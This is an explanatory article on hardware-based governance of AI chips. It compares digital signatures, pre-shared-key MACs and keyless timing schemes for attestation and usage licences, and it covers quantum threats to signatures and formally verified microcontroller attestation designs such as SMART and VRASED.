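# Symmetric keys and physically unclonable functions as alternatives to signatures in AI chip governance

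## What a governed AI chip has to prove, and to whom

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic of training and running large neural networks. Chip governance means controlling AI through these processors. For example, a government might restrict who can buy them, ask where they are, or require permission before they run. Most such proposals rely on digital signatures to let a chip identify itself remotely, but a large enough quantum computer could forge those signatures. One alternative is a secret key that both the chip and the checking party hold. Another is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that makes use of random variation in each chip's manufacture. Whether either can replace signatures depends on what the chip has to prove and to whom.

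### Why governments want chips to identify themselves

Export controls are the immediate reason to want proof from AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the controls themselves give officials no way to check where a chip goes or who uses it after the sale. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion of chips to China and other unauthorised countries indisputable, though its exact volume is unknown.

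The leading technical proposal for verifying a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A "landmark server" in a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. GPS is far more precise, but it works poorly inside data centres and an attacker can fool it with about $200 of equipment. IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's later assessment is less enthusiastic. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and says the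 system would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but has shortcomings that the debate has mostly neglected.

A fast answer locates only the machine that sent it. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the pings while the chips run in China, so the answer has to be one that only the chip could have produced. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and the location-technology vendor GeoComply, describes the usual solution, in which the chip signs the challenge with a private key it holds. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel object that an adversary with physical access might extract the key, and they propose recognising chips by hardware fingerprints instead.

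Governments may also want to know what the chips are doing. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but according to Ansari, regulators there and elsewhere still depend on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes hardware that could report how much computation a training run used, or which chips are wired together, without exposing the developer's secrets. Authentication alone is not enough for this, because a genuine chip can report a false number. The scheme also needs a meter that the owner cannot tamper with, and Ansari says such meters still need research and development.

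Enforcement requires more than a report. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module that blocks a chip from operating unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing its licence. This usage licence is a message that the chip must accept before it continues to work. The proposal is aimed at owners who obtained chips in breach of an export agreement or who refuse a legally required check.

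### Two directions of proof

In location checks and usage reports, the chip is the prover and an authority is the verifier. They use remote attestation, a protocol in which the chip gives a distant party evidence of its identity and of the software it runs. With a usage licence the roles are reversed, and the authority must prove to the chip that the licence is authentic, applies to that particular chip and is not an old one. CNAS makes the same distinction between "verification" and "operating licenses".

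A forged attestation can leave officials believing, for example, that a chip is in Malaysia when it is in China. A forged licence keeps a chip running after it should have stopped, and officials may never see the forgery. If a chip stops answering challenges, the verifier has reason to be suspicious and an address to inspect, but the chip may still be running. If a chip stops receiving new licences, it shuts itself down, provided that its hardware resists tampering.

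### One exchange, with a signature and then with a MAC

Suppose a verifier wants to confirm that a particular chip is answering and check which firmware (the low-level software that controls the device) it is running. The chip received a private key *s* at manufacture, and this key never leaves the chip. Anyone can get the matching public key *p*.

1. The verifier picks a nonce *n*, a random value that it will use only once, and sends it to the chip.
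2. The chip measures its firmware, which gives a value *m*, and computes a signature σ = Sign(*s*, *n* ‖ *m*). The symbol ‖ means that the two values stand end to end.
3. The chip sends back *m* and σ.
4. The verifier computes Verify(*p*, *n* ‖ *m*, σ), which gives the result "valid" or "invalid".

A digital signature is a tag that the private key makes and anyone with the public key can check. Someone with only the public key and many old signatures cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new nonce, a number used only once. Without the nonce, a smuggler could record one valid answer and replay it for years. Nvidia's scheme uses 32-byte nonces, which allow 2²⁵⁶ values, so an accidental repeat is not a practical worry.

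In the symmetric version, the chip and the verifier share a secret key *k* instead of using a key pair. The verifier sends a nonce *n* as before. The chip computes a message authentication code (MAC), *t* = MAC(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*), and returns the measurement *m* and the tag *t*. The verifier computes its own tag from *k*, *n* and *m* and compares it with *t*, so the same key both makes and checks the tag. *k* is called a pre-shared key because the maker has to place it in the chip and give it to the verifier before deployment. Sending it later over an open network would require some other protection, usually public-key cryptography again.

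A correct MAC shows that someone who holds the key *k* produced it. The verifier knows that it did not produce the MAC itself, so if nobody has stolen the key, the chip must have produced it. An outsider cannot draw that conclusion, because the verifier also holds *k* and could have made up the whole exchange.

The same two tools work for licences. The chip supplies the nonce, and the authority returns a licence with a signature or a MAC over it.

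| | What the chip holds | What the authority holds | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by signature | Its own private key (secret) | The chip's public key | Anyone |
| Attestation by MAC | Pre-shared key (secret) | The same pre-shared key (secret) | Nobody without the key |
| Licence by signature | The authority's public key | The authority's private key (secret) | Anyone |
| Licence by MAC | Pre-shared key (secret) | The same pre-shared key (secret) | Nobody without the key |

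The licence rows leave out a large practical difference in how an owner could cheat. Under a signature scheme, the chip contains no secrets, so an owner can't cheat just by reading its contents. The owner must alter the chip, for instance by replacing its public key. One design in Ansari's survey therefore stores the key in memory that is permanently set at manufacture. Under a MAC scheme, an owner who extracts *k* can write licences for that chip indefinitely without altering it.

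### How Nvidia's data-centre chips do it today

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) already use signatures for attestation. Each has a Device Identity Key fused into the hardware and a matching certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of these GPUs, describes a chain of five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, while the provisioner, model and root certificates come from Nvidia's driver software. The verifier starts at the device's certificate and works up to the root, which belongs to Nvidia. Trust in a million GPUs can therefore depend on one public key. Customers can download certificates and public keys for Nvidia's devices from a site the company runs.

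For attestation, the GPU uses another key pair, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware should lead to a different key. Intel's Trust Authority service verifies attestations for customers, and Intel (2026) documents the steps for Nvidia's H100 and B200. Software on the GPU's host server sends the GPU a nonce and collects an attestation report with the certificates. Intel forwards these to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the firmware measurements with Nvidia's reference values and returns a signed result. The result also covers the nonce, the report's signature and whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate. A customer can run the comparison locally, but the reference values and revocation status still come from Nvidia.

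Intel's documentation includes a sample result for a set of Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia's generation after the H100. It records that the nonce matched, the signature was valid and debugging was off. It doesn't include location or the amount of computation, so a governance scheme would have to get location from the timing of the answer and computation from a separate meter. In the sample, the GPU's own certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates for the driver's reference values expire in 2027. Nvidia seems to expect the device's identity to last as long as the hardware. If so, the signature scheme chosen at the factory has to last as long too.

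This technology is mainly used for confidential computing, in which a customer wants evidence that sensitive data is going to genuine, correctly configured hardware. The customer checks the chip and has good reason to want an honest answer. Under export controls, the party holding the chip may be trying to cheat, and CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation service states that the company collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, so a government that relied on the service would also depend on the manufacturer's view of the fleet.

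### What American law would require

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking a condition of exporting advanced AI chips from the United States. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026, when Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century, but it still had to pass this one, and its leaders had not yet released the reconciled text. Eastland's unnamed sources said that the chip measures had changed very little.

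Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a full version in June. It gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips going to or moving within foreign countries, one that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The definition is broad:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
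- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

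An "attestation" in this list is a company's statement and need not involve cryptography. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the version that a House committee approved in March, uses the phrase "legal attestations". The office expected the Commerce Department to need ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That is a small staff for checking chips directly, so companies would presumably do most of the work.

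Huizenga's text does not prescribe signatures, MACs or any other cryptographic method, so the Secretary could accept a scheme that uses either pre-shared keys or signatures. It also does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. In practice, this favours identities that chips already carry, which at Nvidia are signing keys, and leaves usage licences to a later law.

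On 30 November 2026, before the bill had become law, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. During this year's debates over the bill, an industry group to which Nvidia belongs had said that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible.

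### A million chips and three verifiers

Three parties might want to check a fleet about ten times that size, made up of one million AI chips that a single maker has sold to data centres abroad. The maker wants to check them because the law or its own sales terms require it. The exporting government wants to know that none has gone to a forbidden destination, and may not want to rely on the maker's word. An international body, which does not yet exist, would want evidence that rival states will accept, including states that trust neither the maker nor the exporting government. Ansari reviews proposals for such a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. The maker's conflict of interest is already an issue in export control, where CSET recommends that a certified third party run the location servers.

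With signatures, each chip has its own private key and all three verifiers use the maker's root public key, so a fourth verifier could join without receiving any secret. Somebody has to decide separately which of the three may sign the licences that keep a chip running.

To check a MAC, every verifier needs the chip's secret key. A typical key is 32 bytes, so one key for each chip in a fleet of a million takes 32 megabytes. If the three verifiers share one key per chip, each of them can forge a valid answer from any chip. If each has its own key in every chip, there are three million keys to place and protect, and the international body cannot check a tag made for the maker. The complete set is still only 96 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick and is therefore easy to store but also easy to steal.

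## What quantum computers break and what they leave standing

The reason to accept the risk of such a key database is that a quantum computer may one day make today's signatures worthless. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A large quantum computer could forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two kinds in common use.
2. Somebody may build such a computer while chips sold today are still running.
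3. MACs, and the ciphers behind many of them, would survive it.
4. So chips should authenticate with shared secret keys.

We can check the premises now. The conclusion needs separate examination later because some newer signature schemes rely on neither factoring nor elliptic curves, and shared keys have their own drawbacks.

### How Shor's algorithm recovers a private key

An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, *N* has 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and no known method for ordinary computers can factor it in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that could do so.

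The algorithm turns factoring *N* into a search for a repeating pattern. When the successive powers of a chosen number *g* are divided by *N*, the remainders eventually return to 1, after *r* steps. If *r* is even, then *g*^*r* − 1 = (*g*^(*r*/2) − 1)(*g*^(*r*/2) + 1) is a multiple of *N*, and with a probability of at least one half each bracket shares a different prime with *N*. If this fails, the algorithm tries another *g*.

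*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case with *N* = 77 and *g* = 18. Successive powers of 18, divided by 77, leave remainders of 18, 16, 57 and so on, first reaching 1 at the thirtieth power, so *r* = 30. The power at half of *r*, the fifteenth, leaves 43. Subtracting 1 from 43 gives 42, whose greatest common divisor with 77 is 7, and adding 1 gives 44, whose greatest common divisor with 77 is 11. These are the two prime factors of 77. If a signer had used this *N* with a public exponent of 13, a forger could use the factors to compute the private exponent, 37, and sign anything.

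For a 617-digit number, *r* is far too large to find by counting. A quantum computer can put its register into a superposition, a state that combines many values at once, and compute the remainder for all the exponents together. Measuring the register at that point would return only one value, which isn't enough to find *r*. Shor showed that applying a Fourier transform before measuring makes most outcomes cancel and leaves those close to a multiple of 1/*r*. Ordinary arithmetic can then usually recover *r* from the result.

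The same method breaks elliptic-curve keys. The private key is a number *m*, and the public key is the sum of *m* copies of a fixed point on the curve. The quantum computer finds a period that reveals *m*. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attacks on RSA-2048 and on P-256, a standard 256-bit curve, in the formal language of a proof checker. The mathematics behind this premise is not seriously disputed.

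The maker's root key certifies the whole fleet of governed chips. If that key is RSA or elliptic-curve, an attacker would need only the public key and one successful quantum computation to be able to issue certificates for chips that do not exist. Changing the attestation step alone would not be enough. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists firmware updates and secure boot, the check that a device makes on its software at start-up, among the uses of elliptic-curve cryptography. If a chip attests with a MAC but checks its firmware with an elliptic-curve signature, an attacker could sign altered firmware, load it, and have the chip use its own secret key to authenticate a false report.

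### How large the machine would have to be

Qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, make errors far too often for a computation this long. Error correction spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over many unreliable physical ones, so estimates of how many physical qubits are needed depend on the assumed hardware as well as the algorithm. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept the same hardware assumptions: a flat grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours, one error per thousand operations and an error-correction cycle every microsecond.

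Gidney's total of 897,864 physical qubits covers three regions of the machine. Idle storage holds 1,280 logical qubits at 430 physical qubits each, active storage holds 131 at 1,352 each, and computing uses another 170,352 physical qubits. One attempt takes about 12 hours and the method needs about nine on average, so the full run takes just under five days. Gidney rounded these figures up to a million qubits and a week. He saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without assuming better hardware.

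Several groups have since assumed different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses denser error-correcting codes, which need connections between distant qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use atoms that lasers hold and move. Pappalardo and colleagues use "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main types of error. Babbush and colleagues stayed close to Gidney's hardware but targeted elliptic-curve cryptography, whose shorter keys take less computation to break.

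| Estimate | Hardware assumed | RSA-2048 | 256-bit elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | Superconducting grid | 20 million qubits, 8 hours | – |
| Gidney | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million, under a week | – |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Superconducting, distant links | Under 100,000, about a month | – |
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting grid | – | Under 500,000, 18 to 23 minutes |
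| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms | About 102,000, 97 days | About 26,000, 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 22,593, 3.14 days | 29,588, 62 minutes |

The lowest figures depend on the most optimistic assumptions about hardware. Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and Babbush and colleagues think their own half-million-qubit grid is probably easier to build. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that a qubit can go about 100 years without a bit-flip, the type of error that cat qubits suppress. Researchers at Alice & Bob, the French company behind the estimate, have reached 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If a qubit could go only about an hour without a bit-flip, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 45,000 qubits. Their paper is a company preprint, and ScienceAlert's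 *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer* notes that it has not yet been peer reviewed.

No existing quantum computer comes close to the estimates in the table. Cain and colleagues report error-corrected processing on up to 500 atoms, and a separate experiment that trapped 6,100 atoms without computing on them. IBM's Condor chip has 1,121 qubits, according to Jacobs's *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. The lowest estimate is about twenty times Condor's qubit count, which also doesn't account for error rates.

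Still, the requirement keeps falling. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes circuits, found with the help of language models, that use fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, which are demanding three-qubit operations. Gidney's earlier circuits needed 6.5 billion. The newer figure does not include a count of physical qubits, so the size of the machine can't yet be determined from it. Published estimates may also lag behind what the best-informed groups know. Babbush and colleagues, for example, withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers and released a cryptographic proof that they have them.

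Dates are harder to estimate than sizes. According to Jacobs, as of May 2025 IBM was aiming for 100,000 qubits by 2033, and its competitor Quantinuum was aiming for a fully error-corrected machine in 2029. The companies may miss these targets. Gidney does not expect a large enough computer by 2030. He still supports a draft timetable from NIST, the US standards agency, that would discourage vulnerable cryptography after 2030 and forbid it after 2035, because he does not want security to depend on progress being slow.

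A chip made in 2027 that works for eight years would still be running in 2035. Its identity key sits in the hardware, and its public key may be exposed for that whole time, so even a quantum computer that takes months to break each key would be useful to a forger. The premise is only that a quantum computer *may* arrive in time, which is reasonable on this evidence.

### Why searching for a secret key stays hard

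A MAC key has no corresponding public key from which an attacker could compute it. Unless the MAC has some other weakness, an attacker who has recorded a nonce and its tag can only try keys until one reproduces the tag. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can find the right one in about the square root of that number of steps.

Grover's search starts with every key in superposition, each with the same "amplitude", a number whose square gives the probability of measuring that key. Each step flips the sign of the amplitude on the correct key, the one that produces the right tag, and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. With four keys, each amplitude starts at ½. Flipping the correct one gives ½, ½, ½ and −½, which average ¼. Reflection then turns each value *v* into ½ − *v*, so the wrong keys drop to 0, the correct one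 rises to 1, and the search has found the key in one step. With more keys the gain per step is smaller, and the search needs about √*N* steps for *N* keys.

Grover's algorithm needs about 2⁶⁴ steps to find a 128-bit key, which would take about 585,000 years at one microsecond per step. A real step would take longer, because Gidney allows a microsecond for a single cycle of error correction, and each Grover step has to compute the entire MAC.

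Using *M* machines speeds up the search by a factor of only √*M*, because each step works on the result of the one before. The machines can divide the keys, but each must then search *N*/*M* keys, which takes √(*N*/*M*) steps. A million quantum computers would need 585 years, and finishing within one year would take about 340 billion. For a 256-bit key, the size assumed earlier for the fleet of a million chips, one machine would need 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10²⁵ years.

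These figures cover only brute-force search. In *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding*, Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues (2016) agree that Grover's algorithm suggests doubling the key length as the remedy, but object that cryptographers had treated the matter as settled while knowing very little about other quantum attacks on particular ciphers.

### A MAC that no computer can break

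For a simple message there is a way to avoid betting on any cipher. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter described a type of MAC in 1981 whose security does not depend on any problem being hard to compute. The chip and the verifier agree on a large prime *p*, say close to 2¹²⁸, and share two random secret numbers below it, *a* and *b*. The tag for a message *m* is

*t* = *a* · *m* + *b* (mod *p*).

An attacker who sees *m* and *t* learns nothing about *a*, because every possible *a* has exactly one *b* that gives the same tag. To forge a tag for another message *m*′, the attacker has to guess *a* · (*m*′ − *m*) mod *p*. All *p* values are equally likely, so the chance of success is 1/*p*, and no computer, quantum or classical, can improve it. For a message of ℓ blocks, the formula becomes a polynomial in *a* and the chance rises to at most ℓ/*p*.

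But *b* must be new for every message. If the chip uses the same pair twice, the attacker can subtract one tag from the other, which cancels *b*, and solve for *a*. A chip that answers one challenge an hour for ten years needs about 87,600 values of *b*, or 1.4 megabytes at 16 bytes each. For a million chips, the verifier would have to store 1.4 terabytes instead of 32 megabytes. The verifier could afford that storage, but each chip would need over a megabyte of protected memory and a way to make sure it never reuses a value.

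GMAC, a widely used MAC of the same family, saves the space by computing each *b* from a nonce and a short key with a block cipher, a keyed function that scrambles data in fixed-size blocks. Its security then depends on the cipher again, so it loses the unconditional guarantee.

### Attacks that need a quantum question

Kaplan and colleagues found quantum attacks that forge tags for several standard MACs, including GMAC, with very few queries, and a longer key does not help. This looks like the strongest evidence against symmetric cryptography.

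One example is CBC-MAC, which encrypts the first block of a message with a key *k*, combines the result with the second block, encrypts again, and so on. In the version that Kaplan and colleagues analyse, a last encryption with a second key *k*′ produces the tag. The tag of a two-block message, α followed by *x*, is *E*ₖ′(*E*ₖ(*x* ⊕ *E*ₖ(α))), where *E* is the block cipher and ⊕ is bit-by-bit addition without carrying. The attack has three stages.

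1. Choose two different first blocks, α₀ and α₁. There is a secret value *s* = *E*ₖ(α₀) ⊕ *E*ₖ(α₁), and the messages (α₀, *x*) and (α₁, *x* ⊕ *s*) have the same tag for every *x*.
2. Find *s* with Simon's algorithm, a simpler relative of Shor's that detects this kind of hidden repetition. The number of queries grows in proportion to the block length, so a few hundred should do for a 128-bit block. An ordinary search for matching tags needs about 2⁶⁴.
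3. Ask for the tag of (α₀, *m*). The same tag is valid for (α₁, *m* ⊕ *s*), a message that the device never saw.

*Using Simon's Algorithm to Attack Symmetric-Key Cryptographic Primitives* (2016) extends the forgery to messages of a fixed length, which attestation reports might well have. Even Wegman and Carter's construction is vulnerable. The attack on GMAC works even though every query has a different nonce, so replacing GMAC's computed values with truly random ones would not stop it.

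But in their second stage, all these attacks require the device that holds the key to accept a superposition of messages and return the matching superposition of tags. A conventional AI chip cannot do this. It receives a challenge as voltages that represent definite bits, processes it with transistors and sends back one tag. Even an attacker with a quantum computer gets only classical answers from the chip, which leaves Grover's search as the general quantum attack.

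Kaplan and colleagues mention one situation that a chip designer should avoid, in which an attacker receives the keyed device as an obfuscated program and can then run it on his own quantum computer and query it in superposition. A governance scheme would be open to this attack if it hid its key in driver software, but not if the key stayed inside the hardware. A cautious designer can also choose another construction. Kaplan and colleagues saw no obvious way to apply their attacks to CCM mode, and *Quantum-Secure Symmetric-Key Cryptography Based on Hidden Shifts* (2016) proposes a variant of CBC-MAC that replaces bitwise addition with a different operation.

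### Pre-shared keys in official practice

Security agencies and standards bodies already accept pre-shared keys as protection against quantum computers, within limits. The US National Security Agency advises that the pre-shared key option in many commercial protocols may reduce the threat, but warns that the issue can be complex and refers customers to its own experts or to its programme for commercial products that protect classified data. For national security systems in general, the agency keeps AES-256, a block cipher with a 256-bit key, and replaces RSA and elliptic curves with newer public-key algorithms rather than with shared secrets.

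RFC 8784, an internet standard from 2020, adds a pre-shared key to IKEv2, a protocol that sets up encrypted connections for virtual private networks. The two ends carry out their usual public-key exchange and then mix the pre-shared key into the resulting keys. Someone who records the traffic today and breaks the public-key exchange in 2040 still can't read it without the pre-shared key. The standard describes this as a stopgap until quantum-resistant key exchange becomes available.

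The precedent of RFC 8784 applies only partly to chips. Recorded messages can stay valuable for decades, so encryption has to resist quantum computers long before they exist. Chip signatures have to hold only for as long as someone relies on them. A location check, for example, expires within milliseconds, so a smuggler would gain nothing by forging the answer to a 2027 challenge in 2040. The two parties on a private network also normally share a goal, and RFC 8784 protects them from an eavesdropper, whereas the owner of a governed chip may be trying to cheat.

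## Remote attestation with a pre-shared key

Much of the work on attestation with shared keys concerns microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside electricity meters, medical implants and car parts. Many have only a few kilobytes of memory and little room for public-key cryptography, so researchers studied how such a device could use just a pre-shared key to prove what software it runs. They assumed the attacker was malware that arrives over a network and can do anything software can do, but cannot open the chip.

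### Why a MAC is not enough

In the basic MAC exchange, the chip measures its own firmware and sends the result with a tag. If the firmware itself does the measuring, altered firmware can report the value for the clean version. The microcontroller designs give this job to a small piece of protected code, which hashes the device's memory to a short value *h* and computes *t* = MAC(*k*, *h* ‖ *n*), where *n* is the verifier's nonce. The device returns only *t*. The verifier computes the tag for the expected memory contents and compares the two.

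Changing a single bit of memory gives a different tag. The verifier can tell that something has changed but not what. If ten firmware versions are acceptable, it may have to compute ten tags. Some designs feed the memory into the MAC without hashing it first, so the verifier needs a full copy of the expected contents instead of a 32-byte hash.

A hash without a key would prove nothing. As El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) point out in *SMART*, anyone can compute a hash, so malware could hash a clean copy of the software and send that. With a MAC, malware needs the key, or a way to misuse the code that has access to it. There are several ways to try:

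- Malware can read the key from ordinary memory and compute the tag for a clean copy itself.
- It can interrupt the protected code halfway and look for traces of the key in the processor's registers.
- It can jump into the middle of the protected code, past the steps that measure memory, and have the rest compute a tag over data of its choice.
- It can move during an interruption, copying itself into the part of memory that the code has already hashed and erasing the original.

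The device needs hardware that lets only the attestation code read the key, and that code has to run from start to finish without interruption.

### How SMART guards the key

El Defrawy and colleagues put the attestation code in read-only memory (ROM), which software cannot change, and added a check to the circuit that connects the processor to its memory. The check uses the program counter, a register that holds the address of the current instruction. If an instruction outside the ROM tries to read the key, the chip resets. Malware is stored outside the ROM, so its own instructions cannot read the key.

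Further checks allow the program counter to enter the ROM only at the first instruction and to leave it only from the last, so malware cannot reuse fragments of the code. The code also turns off interrupts before it touches the key. A reset or power cut partway through could still leave traces of the key in data memory, so the chip wipes that memory every time it starts.

A correct tag shows what was in memory during the measurement, but malware could take over immediately afterwards. SMART therefore lets the verifier specify an address where execution should continue, with interrupts still off. The verifier then knows that the code it checked also ran.

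El Defrawy and colleagues built SMART into open versions of two common microcontrollers, changing fewer than 200 lines of hardware description in each. The chips grew by about 10%, mostly because of the added ROM. Computing the tag over one kilobyte took 287 milliseconds at 8 MHz.

### What VRASED proved

SMART's designers argued informally that it was secure, but they assumed that interrupts stop as soon as the processor executes the instruction to disable them. There is actually a short delay, and De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, found that it could expose the key. Their design, VRASED, does not depend on that instruction. Its hardware resets the chip if an interrupt arrives while the attestation code is running.

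VRASED has seven properties, each of which blocks a way to cheat:

| Property | What it means | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only the attestation code can read the key | Malware computing its own tags |
| No leakage | No readable trace of the key remains afterwards | Malware searching leftover memory |
| Secure reset | A reset leaves nothing secret within software's reach | An attacker forcing a reset halfway |
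| Functional correctness | The code computes the right MAC and always finishes | Errors in the code itself |
| Immutability | The code sits in ROM | Malware rewriting the code |
| Atomicity | Nothing can interrupt the code | Malware moving during the measurement |
| Controlled invocation | The code runs from its first instruction to its last | Malware reusing fragments |

VRASED also covers direct memory access (DMA), in which another component reads or writes memory without going through the processor. Checking only the program counter does not catch such access. SMART assumed that the device could switch DMA off.

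De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote the hardware rules as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. The rule for access to the key is

**G**: ¬(*PC* ∈ *CR*) ∧ *R* ∧ (*D* ∈ *KR*) → *reset*.

**G** means "always", *PC* is the program counter and *CR* is the range of addresses that holds the attestation code. *R* is true when the processor is reading memory, *D* is the address it is reading and *KR* is the range that holds the key. The formula means that the chip resets whenever an instruction outside the attestation code reads the key. A model checker, which explores every state the circuit can reach, confirmed that the hardware satisfies all ten of its formulas. This took 0.28 seconds on a desktop computer because the circuit is so small.

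VRASED's software uses an existing, formally verified implementation of HMAC, a standard MAC built from a hash function. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues then proved two results about the hardware and software together. First, the tag equals HMAC(KDF(*k*, *n*), *M*), where *M* is the memory as it stood when the attestation code started and KDF derives a one-time key from *k* and the nonce *n*. Second, an attacker who controls all the other software on the device cannot produce a valid tag for contents that the memory does not hold unless they can also forge HMAC, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

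The proofs assume that the processor follows its specification, that the compiler translates the code correctly and that nobody attacks the hardware physically.

VRASED added 193 logic cells to the original 3,044 (6.3%) and needed 4.5 kilobytes of ROM and 2.3 kilobytes of reserved working memory. Attesting 4 kilobytes took 3.6 million clock cycles, or 450 milliseconds at 8 MHz. One elliptic-curve key exchange on the same type of processor takes about 9 million cycles, so a MAC saves both time and space on these devices.

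### Timing instead of a key

SWATT, a scheme from 2004, needs no key and no special hardware. The verifier sends a random seed, and the device must read its memory in an order that depends on the seed and return a checksum before a deadline. To stay hidden, malware must check before each read whether it has altered that address, and if so fetch the clean value from somewhere else. These checks slow the device down, and the verifier looks for the delay.

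The verifier therefore has to know quite precisely how long an honest answer takes. Travel times vary over the internet, and malware can use any extra time the verifier allows for a slow network. Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018) conclude in *ASSURED* that such schemes work only over a direct connection, and only with an idealised checksum function. Network delay does less harm in a location check, where it can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

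A helper machine is an even bigger problem. Without a secret, any computer with a clean copy of the software can compute the checksum, and a fast one can do so well before the deadline. El Defrawy and colleagues note that keyless schemes have to assume "adversarial silence", meaning that no outside machine helps the device. A smuggler who uses a second computer violates this assumption. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presents attacks on the leading schemes of the time that work even under such assumptions.

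### Why requests need authentication too

While a VRASED device attests its memory, it can do nothing else. Two requests per second to measure 4 kilobytes of memory would take up 90% of its time, so anyone who can send it messages could keep it from doing its normal work.

The remedy is to make the verifier prove its identity first. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes how VRASED does this. The verifier attaches an HMAC over the challenge, computed with the shared key, and the device checks it before starting the measurement. Each challenge must also be a larger number than the last one the device accepted, so that an attacker can't record a genuine request and resend it.

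Challenges that are rising numbers can be easy to predict, which makes it more important for the device to authenticate the verifier's requests. If the device answered anyone, a cheating owner could run clean firmware, collect answers to the next thousand challenges, then load altered firmware and send the stored answers as the challenges arrived. The device prevents this by answering only requests that carry the verifier's tag.

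Authentication reduces the load from false requests but does not remove it, because the device still has to check each one. SMART's processor took 48 milliseconds to compute an HMAC over 32 bytes, so about 20 false requests per second would still keep it busy. Checking signatures would probably take such a device longer, since the elliptic-curve key exchange takes over a second at 8 MHz. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, reviewed 40 protocols for attesting groups of devices and found that many authenticate whoever starts the process to reduce the load from false requests.

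### A new key for each layer of software

In SMART and VRASED, the device's long-term key stays the same whatever software the device runs. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, instead has an approach in which the key depends on the software. Its Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a small mechanism that runs when the device starts, before any software that can change.

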